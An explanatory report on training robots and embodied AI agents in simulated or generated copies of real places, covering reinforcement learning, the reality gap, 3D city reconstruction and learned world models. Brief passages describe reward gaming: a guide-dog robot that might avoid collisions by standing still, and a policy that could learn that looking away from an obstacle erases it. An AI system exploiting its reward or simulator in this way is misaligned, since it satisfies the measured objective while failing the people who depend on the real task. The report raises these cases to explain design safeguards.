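# Simulated Copies of the Earth as Training Grounds for Robots, and the Problem of Transfer to the Real World

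## What it means to train a robot in a simulated world

Training a robot in simulation means letting a virtual copy of the robot practise in a virtual world, then loading what it has learned onto the physical machine. Researchers call this last step sim-to-real transfer, and they call any AI system that senses and acts through a body, physical or simulated, an embodied agent. Walking robots, drones and robot hands have all learned skills this way. Since 2025, several companies have begun building the virtual worlds from satellite, aerial and street imagery of the real Earth, so that a robot could practise on a copy of the street where it will later work. Transfer is the hard part, and roboticists have worried about it for more than thirty years.

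### One delivery robot

A knee-high delivery robot carries groceries along a pavement. Machines like this still depend mostly on people to drive them, either on the spot or remotely, according to *Towards Autonomous Micromobility through Scalable Urban Simulation* (2025). Suppose the robot's makers want it to drive itself.

A robot's cameras and wheel sensors deliver an observation perhaps ten times a second. The observation captures only part of the state, which is the whole physical situation, including the cyclist hidden behind a van and the slipperiness of the paving. The robot then takes an action, such as a forward speed and a rate of turn. The world moves to its next state, a new observation arrives, and a number called the reward scores the step. The policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot sences into its next action. On a real pavement, physics determines the next state.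 A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and computes the next state and what the robot would sense there.

The robot guide dog in *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) learned to follow pavements in a loop much like this one. Its simulator generates random layouts of paths, intersections, walls, obstacles and pedestrians around the robot and its handler. The observation is a colour picture of the scene from above and the two previous pictures. The action sets forward speed, sideways speed and turn. The reward favours moderate forward speed and avoiding obstacles. The simulator also constantly pushes the robot forward, presumably because the robot could otherwise learn to avoid collisions by standing still.

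Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the standard formulation, the aim is the policy π with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now.

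Changing the size of a reward or penalty can change what a robot learns to do. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 point per metre and loses 40 for a collision. Squeezing past a pedestrian saves two seconds, enough for three more metres, but causes a collision one time in twenty. Ignoring the discount, the gain is 3 points and the expected loss is 2, so training will favour squeezing past. If only the penalty changes, to 100, the expected loss becomes 5 and training will favour waiting.

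Imitation learning starts from recordings of an expert, here perhaps the remote operators who drive the robot today. Its simplest form is behavioural cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as ordinary supervised learning on pairs of a situation and the expert's action in it. The policy learns to reproduce the expert's actions, which the method assumes were good. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also covers a second approach, inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward that the expert was pursuing. If an operator always slows down near a school gate, cloning copies the slowing down, whereas inverse reinforcement learning might infer a penalty for passing close to children, which a policy could then apply elsewhere. *LeRobot* (2026) points out that cloning spares engineers from designing a reward and reduces the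 risk that comes with exploration. However, the recordings cover only situations that the operators encountered, so they include few of the bad situations that good operators usually avoid.

### Why not practise on the real street?

A robot that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, and mistakes on a real pavement are expensive. Real attempts use up time, equipment, energy and the labour of people who supervise and reset the robot (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, *Physical AI*, 2026). A failure may also break something or leave the robot stuck. When a simulated robot falls into the road, nothing is damaged, and the program puts it back on the pavement at once.

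*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulators can run faster than real time and that modern ones run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. Even at ordinary speed, a thousand simulated robots gather a thousand hours of experience in an hour, which would take a single real robot about six weeks of driving day and night. Simulations are also repeatable, so engineers can run two policies through exactly the same encounter with a pedestrian, which they can't do on a real street.

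The best reason to train a robot in simulation may be to prepare it for rare dangers. Nobody can ethically make a child run out in front of a real robot thousands of times, and waiting for it to happen by chance would yield too few cases to learn from. A simulator can start every episode two seconds before the child appears. However, Liu and David (2026) point out in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* that simulated data tend to be clean and often lack the noise, variety and rare events of real data. Real streets also have dangers that the builders of a hand-made simulator didn't think to include.

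### Digital twins, of streets and of weather

A simulated street can be invented, like the guide dog's random layouts, or it can copy a real one. A copy is often loosely called a digital twin. The term came out of planning work at NASA around 2010, where it meant a simulation that mirrors the life of one specific spacecraft or aircraft. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) set a demanding standard: data from the physical twin must keep updating the virtual one, the virtual one must be able to predict, and its predictions must feed back into decisions about the physical one. Several experts told the committee that the term has no agreed definition.

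By that standard, a street scanned only once is not a digital twin. A weaker definition is more useful for robot training, in which a digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular real object, place or system, built from data about it and checked against such data. The checking requirement makes this definition meaningful because it ties the copy to things people can measure, such as the height of a kerb.

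"Digital twin of the Earth" already refers to models of weather and climate, which are easy to confuse with simulated worlds for training robots. Destination Earth, a European Union programme launched in 2022, aims to build a digital replica of the Earth system by 2030 and entered its third phase this year (European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, *Destination Earth moves into its third phase*, 2026). The programme has two twins. One uses three global models to project the climate decades ahead, with hourly output at a resolution of 5 to 10 kilometres (Doblas-Reyes, Kontkanen and colleagues, *The Destination Earth digital twin for climate change adaptation*, 2025). The other simulates extreme weather at a resolution of 4.4 kilometres globally and 500 to 750 metres over Europe (*Beyond Resolution*, 2025). Earth-2, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is a family of AI weather models and tools.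 One of the models forecasts more than 70 variables, including temperature, pressure, wind and humidity, up to 15 days ahead. Another predicts local storms over the next six hours at kilometre resolution.

These systems arguably deserve the name "twin" more than most scanned streets do, because weather models continually take in observations of the real atmosphere and their forecasts inform real decisions. But their grids are too coarse for a robot to practise in. Bauer, Hoefler and colleagues (2024), in *Digital twins of Earth and the computing challenge of human interaction*, put a global one-kilometre grid at roughly 17,520 by 36,000 points, or about 630 million. A delivery robot has to tell a kerb from a ramp, which requires points centimetres apart. At a spacing of four centimetres, one square kilometre of city needs about as many points as the whole planet does at one kilometre.

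Finer grids would not make weather twins much more useful for training robots, because these twins model air and water. They don't simulate paving for a wheel to grip, the view from a camera at knee height, or the effects of a robot's actions. NVIDIA advertises Earth-2 data "down to street level", but the data come from weather models such as ICON and WRF, so they describe the weather at street level. A robot's simulated world needs surfaces the robot can see and touch, and objects that move when it pushes them.

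### Three ways to make such a world

The oldest way to make a simulated world is to build it by hand. Artists or programs lay out three-dimensional shapes and assign materials and lighting, a renderer draws what the robot's camera would see, and a physics engine computes motion, contact and friction. Every quantity in such a world is known and adjustable, so an engineer can simulate wetter paving by lowering its friction value. Building this way is laborious, and Aljalbout and colleagues observe that builders tend to use clean layouts and simplified shapes to save computation. Details such as broken slabs and overgrown hedges are therefore left out.

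Developers can also build a simulated world from measurements of a real place, an approach called real-to-sim. Software uses photographs taken from many positions to work out a three-dimensional scene that would produce them. One popular method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small translucent blobs. The result can look very like the place, but a robot needs more than appearance. Aljalbout and colleagues split the task into recovering geometry, recovering how things move and respond to force, and recovering appearance. Photographs are a poor guide to the second of these. A picture of a wheelie bin shows its shape and colour but not whether it is empty or holds forty kilos of rubbish, which affects what happens when a robot bumps into it.

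The newest approach uses no explicit shapes or equations. It relies on a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what the robot will observe next, given past observations and an action. When the network runs repeatedly on its own output, it works as a kind of simulator. The robot "drives forward" and the network produces the next picture of the street. Builders don't have to model the bin, but the network will treat it as solid only as far as it has learned to in training. Builders can also mix the three approaches, for instance by placing hand-made pedestrians in a reconstructed street.

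### The reality gap

All of these worlds are wrong somewhere. The reality gap is the set of differences between simulator and world that change how a policy performs. Aljalbout and colleagues keep it apart from the performance gap, which for a given policy π is

G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the expected total of discounted rewards in simulation or in reality. Engineers cannot get rid of every difference, and they do not need to. If a policy tolerates the differences it meets, it transfers anyway. That is the reasoning behind domain randomisation, which varies the simulator during training. The survey states the aim of transfer as making G small, and this needs a rider: a policy that is equally useless in both worlds has a G of zero. What the owner of the delivery robot wants is a high J_real.

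The survey sorts the causes of the gap into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. This report divides them into observation, dynamics, actuation and timing, because timing is the most useful part of system design to consider for a robot on a pavement.

Observation errors arise when simulated sensors give readings that real ones would not. For example, simulators often don't model how satellite positioning signals bounce off buildings. A policy that learned to rely on position readings in such a simulator may steer a real robot three metres to the right of the pavement on a street lined with tall buildings.

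Errors in the simulated dynamics make the simulated world respond wrongly to the robot's actions. A robot that brakes from speed v with locked wheels on flat ground needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. At 1.5 metres a second, it needs 14 centimetres on dry paving (μ = 0.8) and 57 centimetres on wet leaves (μ = 0.2). A robot trained only on dry paving that learned to brake 30 centimetres from the kerb would go over the edge on wet leaves.

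Actuation is the step from command to movement. Most simulators model a motor as delivering exactly the requested force instantly, but real motors and their electronics have dead zones near zero speed, where small commands do nothing. In simulation, the delivery robot can creep the last few centimetres to a customer's door, but on a real doorstep it stays still until the command grows large enough, then lurches.

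Timing errors remain even if the other three parts are perfect. Suppose the robot's wheels respond 200 milliseconds after the camera's exposure, but the simulator included no delay. At 1.5 metres a second, the robot moves 30 centimetres in that time, and a pedestrian crossing its path moves about as far. The robot then steers around the place where the pedestrian was when the camera took the image.

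When a robot ends up in the gutter, it is hard to tell from the outside whether it misjudged its position, skidded, responded badly to a command or reacted late. Gao and colleagues likewise note that when a robot hand closes without gripping a cup, finding the cause takes evidence from each component.

### The 1990s

The idea of a reality gap comes from evolutionary robotics, a field that bred robot controllers over many generations. Researchers scored a population of controllers on a task, let the better ones reproduce with mutations, and repeated the process. This took so many trials that simulation was an obvious shortcut. But in 1992 Rodney Brooks, one of the best-known roboticists of the time, thought it nearly certain that "programs which work well on simulated robots will completely fail on real robots".

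In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey at the University of Sussex tested training in simulation in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, and the phrase "reality gap" caught on. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They measured how its sensors and motors behaved, fitted equations to the measurements, and built a simulator from them, in which they evolved small neural networks to avoid obstacles or seek a light. One obstacle-avoidance run involved a thousand evaluations of two twenty-second trials each, which would have taken about eleven hours on the robot but took about forty minutes on a workstation.

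The experiment compared simulations with no random noise in the sensors and motors, as much noise as on the real robot, and double that amount. The researchers did five runs per task at each noise level, then loaded the networks onto the real Khepera and marked out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. For obstacle avoidance, the averages were 6.2 with no noise, 8.0 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double; for light seeking, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. These are subjective marks on a handful of runs, so the decimals mean little, but realistic noise scored highest on both tasks, and the failure that Brooks had called a near certainty did not occur with this robot.

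The individual failures are more informative than the averages. Two networks scored well in simulation by relying on something that was true only of the simulator. In the noiseless simulator, one robot turned exactly ninety degrees every time it met a wall, so it circled its arena indefinitely. The real Khepera never turns exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off the circuit and ran into things because its network ignored the sensors on one side. Too much noise also caused failures. One light-seeker from the double-noise simulator moved forward only when random jolts raised both its light readings at the same moment. On the real robot, with fewer jolts, it jittered on the spot and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

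Jakobi and colleagues were cautious about generalizing from their success. The Khepera was probably much easier to simulate than most robots, and its obstacle-avoidance environment was a wooden box half a metre square containing four cardboard cylinders. They expected their approach to become less feasible rather quickly as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex, and thought such cases would still require evolution on real hardware, at least for the time being.

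## Building a 3D copy of the Earth from satellite, aerial and street images

Jakobi and colleagues could measure everything in the Khepera's half-metre box. Nobody can do that for a city, so its copy has to be built mostly from photographs, and every camera position misses something. Satellite photographs taken from almost straight above show roofs and roads but few walls. Photographs from an aircraft show walls but not the pavement under an awning, and those from a car show shopfronts but few roofs. The companies and laboratories now copying cities differ mainly in which photographs they have and how they handle the parts missing from all of them.

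### How Gaussian splatting works

Many of these groups store a city as Gaussian splats, which are small translucent blobs. Each blob is densest at its centre and fades outwards, and software can stretch it into a disc or a needle. *WildCity* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the properties the computer stores for each blob: position, rotation, size, opacity, and a colour that depends on the viewing direction, so a window can glint from one side only.

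To draw a picture, the renderer flattens the blobs onto the image and works through those that cover a given pixel, from nearest to farthest. The pixel's colour is

C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

where cᵢ is the colour of the i-th blob and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. If a red blob with opacity 0.6 lies in front of a grey one with opacity 0.5, red gets a weight of 0.6 and grey gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The remaining 0.2 goes to whatever lies behind them.

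Software can fit the blobs to the photographs because it can calculate how a small change in any blob would change the picture. The program starts from a rough cloud of points, draws the scene from a real camera's position, and compares the drawing with the photograph taken there. It then adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference and repeats this over all the photographs. Han and colleagues also correct the recorded camera positions during fitting, because small errors in them misalign the views and blur the scene.

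A good match to the photographs does not guarantee correct shapes. A small grey blob nearby can look the same as a large grey blob far away, and only photographs from other positions can distinguish them. Han and colleagues fitted a 250-metre stretch of Atlanta and compared distances in the model with laser measurements. With a separate model for the sky, the average error was 13 metres, much of it probably from distant surfaces. Without one, blobs had to represent the sky too, and the error rose to 149 metres. Yet the pictures got only slightly worse. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how closely the model's picture matches a photograph, fell from 25.4 to 24.7 decibels.

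### From a satellite picture to a 3D city

Fitting blobs requires many overlapping photographs of each place. Nobody has these for most of the planet, but satellite pictures exist almost everywhere. In June 2026 Amap, Alibaba's mapping service, presented ABot-Earth 0.5, a model that generates a 3D scene from a satellite picture. *ABot-Earth 0.5* (Qian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model works.

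The team began by reconstructing real places from satellite images taken from several angles, oblique photographs from aircraft, and drone and street-level footage. It fitted blobs to these images in projects covering hundreds of square kilometres. Software removed cars and pedestrians and evened out differences in light, weather and season. Some of the reconstruction was partly invented. A generative network supplied the texture of façades where the images came from orbit, and the team used generative methods elsewhere for surfaces that the cameras had barely seen.

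The team then cut the scenes into overlapping tiles 200 metres square, cleaned out floating debris, and rendered each tile from virtual cameras at many heights and angles. One camera imitated a satellite, and the team paired its picture with the tile's 3D scene to make a training example. Automatic checks removed poor tiles, using a vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text) to score the pictures for sharpness and visible faults.

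A tile is hard to generate directly because it holds millions of blobs, so the model first learns to compress a tile into a much shorter code and to expand the code back into blobs. It then learns to generate codes that fit a given view from above. The model has a small reality gap of its own, because it trains on imitation satellite pictures but has to work from real ones, which have haze and varying angles. Before generation, software rescales each real picture to the training resolution, and a vision-language model helps adapt the input to that picture's quirks.

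In one pass, the model covers a block of 1.6 by 1.6 kilometres, 64 times the area of a training tile. It slides a window across the picture and blends the overlapping parts as it generates them, which removes most of the seams. It does not yet blend across the borders between blocks.

The finished city has six levels of detail. The model produces the three finest, and a statistical method thins out the blobs to make the three coarser ones. As a user moves around the map, Amap's software loads fine tiles nearby and coarse ones in the distance, so the user's computer draws only a small part of the whole at any time.

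### Checking the production figures

Qian and colleagues put the world's built-up land at about 800,000 square kilometres, or 312,500 blocks of 2.56 square kilometres. Each block takes about 25 minutes, so 1,000 graphics processors working in parallel would need about 5.4 days. The team's estimate of under ten days is therefore plausible, since it leaves room for slow blocks and restarts. But the result would cover only built-up land, which is about 0.16 per cent of the Earth's surface and roughly half a per cent of its land. At launch, Amap showed an even smaller area, with over 300 cities in more than 190 countries.

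Qian and colleagues give inconsistent blob counts. They report a total of 3.2 trillion blobs in 320,000 blocks, or 10 million per block, but they also give 100 million per block. In another passage, they give the total as only "hundreds of billions".

Which figure is right matters to a robot's owner. Ten million blobs over 2.56 square kilometres is about four per square metre of ground, and those four also have to cover the walls and trees. A hundred million would be about 39 per square metre, which still leaves neighbouring blobs some 16 centimetres apart, about the height of a kerb. Han and colleagues, working from street level, use around 12 million blobs for a single kilometre of road.

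### Realistic, but is it the right street?

Qian and colleagues measure realism with the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its features. Each set of images then has an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together, and the distance between two sets is

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

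where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better. ABot-Earth 0.5 scored 16.1, against 69.5 for the best earlier system, EarthCrafter.

The paper offers this comparison "for reference only" because the earlier systems' scores come from different reference images and camera positions, so the improvement may not be as large as it looks. The reference images are also rendered from 3D reconstructions rather than photographed, so a flaw that the reconstructions and the generated scenes share barely lowers the model's score.

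FID also compares whole collections of images and does not measure whether a particular building is correct, so a model that filled a real street with convincing but wrong houses could score very well. The delivery robot needs the houses to be correct. A satellite picture shows where a building stands, but the model has to infer the steps, ramp and doorway at the front largely from what it learned in other places. A digital twin in the sense used earlier has to agree with measurements of its original, and Qian and colleagues do not test their generated façades against surveyed ones. Until someone does, it is more accurate to call a generated district a plausible neighbourhood on a real street plan than a digital twin.

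The generated scenes also suit aerial views better than street-level ones. The team next plans to bring the technology "from the sky down to the ground", with street-level detail. Drones would be the natural first users, and Qian and colleagues name drone navigation, obstacle avoidance and control as applications, but their evaluation includes no real or simulated drones.

### Google Earth and photogrammetry

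The 3D cities in Google Earth are made with photogrammetry, an older method that measures a place instead of generating it. An aircraft photographs a district from many overlapping positions, and software finds the same point, such as the corner of a roof, in several pictures. Each picture gives a line from the camera through that corner, and the corner lies where the lines cross. For two identical cameras side by side, the distance to the corner is Z = fB/d, where f is the focal length, B is the distance between the cameras and d is how far the corner shifts between the two images. The software joins millions of such points into a mesh of triangles and covers it with the photographs.

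Qian and colleagues compared their own model, ABot-Earth 0.5, with Google Earth, so they had a stake in the result. People who rated both gave Google Earth higher marks for geometry and texture, but gave ABot-Earth 0.5 a higher mark for overall appearance. Qian and colleagues suggest that people reward pleasing light and colour even when the details are worse. If so, overall appearance is a poor basis for choosing a robot's training ground.

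According to the same source, Google's detailed 3D data cover only well-surveyed cities, and often little beyond the central business district. In an example from Ireland, Google Earth showed a flat map where ABot-Earth 0.5 generated buildings. Changes on the ground also take months or years to appear in Google's 3D model, whereas ABot-Earth 0.5 can generate a square kilometre in under ten minutes. This comparison somewhat overstates the generator's advantage, because the scene is only as recent as the satellite picture used to make it.

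Developers can access Google's 3D tiles only through a restricted interface, which makes the tiles awkward to use in a simulator. Google's Street View images have also been used with Genie, a learned world model covered in the next section.

### 51WORLD's plan to clone the Earth

The Beijing company 51WORLD has the largest target. Its Earth Clone project, launched in 2017, aims to copy all 510 million square kilometres of the planet's surface, as Lee explains in *Beijing 51WORLD Digital Twin Technology sets its eyes on cloning Earth*. The company says it combines Gaussian splatting with generated content and gives its digital objects physical properties such as collision and friction.

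According to 51WORLD's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), 51Earth, the division in charge of the project, brought in RMB 17.8 million of the company's RMB 347.8 million that year, or about 5 per cent. Nearly four-fifths came from the division that builds digital models to order for customers such as cities and industrial parks. *51World faces IPO reality check* (Lee, 2025) describes the slow payments and thin margins in that business.

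51Earth's results for the first half of 2026 are weaker still. Its revenue fell to RMB 0.1 million, from RMB 2.1 million a year earlier, according to 51WORLD's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Half-year figures for such a small division can vary widely, and most of its 2025 revenue came in the second half, so spending may be a better guide. When the company listed its shares in Hong Kong in December 2025, it earmarked HK$194.9 million of the proceeds for 51Earth. Six months later it had spent none of that, though it had put about HK$64 million into its other two divisions. It has until the end of 2028 to use the money, so it may simply plan to spend it later.

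51WORLD also wants its own satellite images. It and a partner have formally begun developing an imaging satellite, ECS-1, which they bill as the first commercial one dedicated to AI for the physical world, according to 付 (2026), in *五一视界上半年收入约1.24亿元，物理AI核心收入同比大增545%*. The company hopes to have more than a thousand robots working with its AperOne software by the end of this year. These plans are not evidence that a robot has learned anything in a copy of the Earth.

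### Niantic Spatial, and who else wants a map like this

Niantic Spatial, which split off from the maker of Pokémon Go in 2025, collects ground and aerial images to build models of particular sites. Its paper *Ground Truth* argues that learned world models portray plausible places instead of real ones. It proposes training and testing robots in a copy of the site where they will work, then using their experience there to improve the copy. This is a sales argument as well as a scientific one, but the concern applies equally to generated cities.

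Over a few days in the summer of 2026, Niantic Spatial flew drones over about four square kilometres of Rancho Cordova, California, and turned the pictures into a 3D model. Ahmed (2026), in *Niantic Spatial and HMCI Are Building the Foundation*, reports that the city's partner, the Human Machine Collaboration Institute, is already running traffic simulations in it. Modelling the rest of the city is still an ambition. Ahmed writes that a user can read a building sign and measure the width of a street in the model, and stresses that the geometry must be accurate enough to measure, but gives no figure for the model's error. The announcement also doesn't describe any robot trained in the model. Niantic Spatial's separate work on humanoid robots with the robotics company Flexion relates to how to make a scan solid.

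Niantic Spatial lists defence and intelligence on its website as an industry it serves, alongside embodied AI and oil and gas. The company sells a system that works out a camera's position from its images. This would help a delivery robot on a street where tall buildings disturb satellite positioning, or a military drone whose satellite signal an enemy has jammed. An accurate, current model of a city is also useful for planning an operation there. People who let a company scan their street for delivery robots may not have agreed to military or intelligence uses.

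### What agents have managed in copied cities

University groups have built smaller copies and published results on how well AI agents navigated them. These results are more informative than the companies' announcements, but most of the agents were general-purpose AI models that choose actions from pictures and text, rather than policies trained for a robot.

WildCity, the dataset Han and colleagues used in their experiments, comes from self-driving vehicles in six American cities: Atlanta, Arlington, Ann Arbor, Eden Prairie, Grand Rapids and Miami. It contains 18 drives averaging 84 kilometres, or 1,507 kilometres in all, with images from six cameras and distance measurements from a laser scanner. The term "city scale" fits the recordings better than the models built from them, since modelling a five-kilometre stretch already takes about 60 million blobs and two graphics processors with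 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Longer stretches also look worse. With the same number of blobs, quality fell faster in a real city than in a synthetic one as the route grew. Memory is therefore not the only limit, and errors in camera position and changes in light probably add up along the way.

The blobs are most reliable along the path the car drove. Away from it, Han and colleagues found broken shapes and floating smears with every method they tried. A generative repair network cleaned up some of the damage, but where the underlying model is weak, it can add things that don't exist. This is a serious limitation for the delivery robot, which travels on the pavement. Its camera sits metres to the side of the car's path and close to the ground, where it would see the undersides of parked cars and the faces of kerbs that the car's cameras saw badly or not at all.

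As a proof of concept, Han and colleagues ran an existing driving model, Alpamayo 1, in one of these reconstructions. They report smooth driving and plausible reasoning but no success rate. The model chooses where to go next and the simulation only draws the view from that spot, so the test provides little evidence of how a real car would brake or skid.

One way to avoid bad views is to keep the agent on the recorded path. *360CityArena* (Watanabe, Miyai and colleagues, 2026) does this for Akihabara, a crowded shopping district in Tokyo. It links 602 stretches of 360-degree video, covering 85 streets in an area of about 750 by 650 metres. The agent can look in any direction and choose a way at each junction, but it can move only where the camera went. The video shows real passers-by, but they are recorded, so they can't react to the agent, and the agent can't touch anything.

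The 175 tasks in Akihabara include finding a landmark, following a route on a map and counting objects. People succeeded on 77.3 per cent of them and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 17.1 per cent. Google has replaced that 2025 model several times, so the gap may well be smaller today. Oddly, removing the map that showed the agent where it was did not consistently hurt performance, and on some tasks it helped.

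*UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent walk freely through a copy of all of Hong Kong. This is possible because the city's Lands Department publishes a 3D network of footpaths and a textured mesh of the whole territory, made from oblique aerial photographs. The mesh is both the visible city and the surface that stops the agent from walking through walls. It is a single fixed surface, so a litter bin in it is a bump in the ground and will not tip over when hit.

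Human testers completed all 810 UrbanGround tasks within the 150-step limit. The models correctly answered questions about their immediate surroundings between 53 and 79 per cent of the time. On short walks to a named place, the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, arrived within 15 metres of the goal in 81 per cent of attempts. On walks of several streets, its success rate fell to 5 per cent, which was still the highest of the twelve models in the main results.

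The models rarely failed on long walks because they set off in the wrong direction, since more than half of these attempts ended closer to the goal than they began. They usually failed because they could not recover after being blocked. GPT-5.5 managed it on one walk, where it was blocked by a hedge but found the ramp to a footbridge and crossed there. On another, it headed straight across a road towards its goal, met an obstacle in the middle, and kept trying to walk forward.

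The models were also poor at staying on footpaths and avoiding collisions. During the question tasks, they spent between 20 and 26 per cent of their time off the footpath network, sometimes because crossing the road directly was quicker. When moving pedestrians were present, collision rates ranged from 76 to 90 per cent.

These numbers reflect the models more than the copied city. The map in UrbanGround never shows a computed route, whereas a real delivery robot would have a route planner and a controller built to avoid people. In one respect the simulation is easier than a real street, because it pauses while the models compute their next action. Real pedestrians keep walking, so a policy tuned in the paused simulation would run into the timing errors described earlier as soon as it was used on a real pavement.

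### The places with no good copy

Most detailed copies are of places that already had good maps. WildCity, the Rancho Cordova model, 360CityArena and UrbanGround together cover six American cities, part of a seventh, a district of Tokyo, and Hong Kong. None of these places is in Africa, Latin America, Europe or South Asia. Google Earth's measured 3D data reach further, but Qian and colleagues identify developing countries, smaller cities and the outer districts of covered cities as gaps.

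ABot-Earth 0.5 is meant to fill those gaps, but its output is hardest to check there, because a town without an aerial survey has none to compare the generated scene with. A model that learned about street fronts in well-surveyed cities may also get them wrong elsewhere. It could put a smooth kerb in Kampala where the real street has an open drain, and a robot trained on the copy would learn to drive into the drain. Amap's 300 cities are also spread thinly, averaging fewer than two per country.

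These copies focus on built-up land and leave out farms, forests and most country roads, so they are of little use for training agricultural robots. Even in a well-mapped city, aerial cameras miss underpasses, covered markets and the ground beneath footbridges, where a delivery robot may have to go.

The table compares the systems. "None reported" in the last column means the sources discussed here describe no physical robot running a policy trained in that copy.

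| System | Coverage | Source data | Viewpoint | Can an agent touch things? | Policy trained there and run on a robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABot-Earth 0.5, from Qian and colleagues | Over 300 cities at launch; all built-up land is the aim | Satellite images, plus a model trained on reconstructed real scenes | Air | No contact surfaces described | None reported |
| Google Earth, as described by Qian and colleagues | Well-surveyed cities | Overlapping aerial photographs | Air | Not in the viewer | None reported |
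| Earth Clone, from 51WORLD | Whole Earth is the aim | Scans and generated content; own satellite in development | Varies by project | Yes, according to the company | None reported |
| Rancho Cordova model, from Ahmed | About 4 square km | Drone photographs | Air | Not described | None reported |
| WildCity, from Han and colleagues | 1,507 km of driving in six US cities | Vehicle cameras and laser scanner | Road | No | None reported |
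| UrbanGround, from Ju and colleagues | All of Hong Kong | Government mesh from aerial photographs | Pedestrian | Yes, but scanned objects cannot move | None reported |
| 360CityArena, from Watanabe and colleagues | About 750 by 650 m of Tokyo | 360-degree street video | Pedestrian, on recorded paths | No | None reported |

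## Generating real places frame by frame with learned world models

Very little moves in the copied cities described in the last section. A learned world model computes what the robot will see next instead of looking it up in a fixed copy, so a cyclist can swerve and rain can start. The best-known learned world models are Google DeepMind's Genie series. Since May 2026, a Genie world can start from Street View images of a real place.

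### Predicting the next frame

Write o for an observation, here a video frame, and a for an action. A world model learns the probabilities

p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ₋ₕ, …, oₜ, aₜ)

which give the chance of each possible next frame, given the action, the current frame and the h frames before it. During training, the network predicts the next frame of a recording, and a program compares the prediction with the frame that really followed and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Over many recordings, the network picks up regularities that nobody wrote down, for instance that a wall grows as the camera approaches it.

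Recordings that include the actions are scarce. Driving logs and computer games store the steering or the key press alongside each frame, but most internet video doesn't. The first Genie, from 2024, learned from 30,000 hours of 2D platform game video by inferring an action from the change between frames.

The same frame can lead to several futures. If a cyclist ahead might pass on the left or the right, a network that predicted the average would draw a faint cyclist on each side. World models therefore usually pick one possible future at random. This gives a robot varied practice, but engineers who want to test two policies with the same cyclist have to use the same random numbers for both.

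To run as a simulator, the network takes its own output as the next input. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, the Genie researcher Jack Parker-Holder calls the result "more of a language model than a classic video model". A language model writes a word, adds it to the text and computes the next. An ordinary video generator makes the whole clip at once, so nobody can steer it halfway through.

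The recordings also limit which actions the model can predict the results of accurately. Like the operators' recordings used for imitation learning, footage of good drivers contains few mistakes. A robot that learns by trial and error will make many early on, and the model will have been trained on few examples of what happens next.

### Drift and lost memory

Small errors build up when a model runs on its own output. As a simplified picture, let eₜ be the error in the position of a kerb at frame t, and suppose

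eₜ₊₁ = Leₜ + ε

where ε is the new error that each frame adds and L is the factor by which the model magnifies the error already there. Take ε as one millimetre, always to the left, at 24 frames a second. With L at 1, the kerb is 1.44 metres out of place after a minute. With L at 1.001, it is 3.2 metres out. If the new errors point left and right at random and L is 1, they mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 4 centimetres.

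L tends to exceed 1 because the network is trained on real frames but in use receives frames it generated itself, with flaws such as slightly smeared edges or a lamp post that is a little too thin. It wasn't trained on frames with these flaws, so its next frame is worse. Developers can reduce the problem by making the network continue from its own predictions during training, or by adding noise to the training frames.

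Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) write in *Genie 3* that generating a world frame by frame is generally harder than generating a whole video because errors accumulate.

Lost memory has a different cause. If the network takes in only the last h frames, earlier frames cannot affect its output. Willison (2024) described an extreme case in Oasis, a generated imitation of the game Minecraft, which produced a new world whenever the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground. Genie 2, released a month later, partly fixed this. Zhou, Du and colleagues, in *Learning 3D Persistent Embodied World Models*, describe the same weakness in many video models for robots and add an explicit 3D memory of what the model has already generated.

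Suppose the delivery robot stops for a van, turns to look for another way round, and turns back after the van has dropped out of the model's memory. The model has to draw something there, and an empty pavement is quite plausible. A policy trained in this world could learn that looking away from an obstacle removes it.

### Genie 3 and Street View

Genie 3, announced in August 2025, was the first Genie model to respond in real time. It generates a world from a text description at 24 frames a second in 720p. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory reaches back as far as a minute. A user can type in an event, such as a change in the weather, while the world is running.

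DeepMind tested Genie 3 with SIMA, its agent for 3D virtual settings. SIMA was given a goal in each world and pursued it by sending navigation actions. Genie 3 received only the actions, as a simulator should, because if it also received the goal, it could generate a success that the agent's actions had not produced. The announcement gives examples but no success rate, and SIMA has no physical body.

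LingBot-World, an open model from the Robbyant Team, now does something similar. It generates 16 frames a second with a delay of under a second and stays consistent for minutes, according to *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026). The delay matters less for a policy in training than for a human player, because the policy can wait for the next frame.

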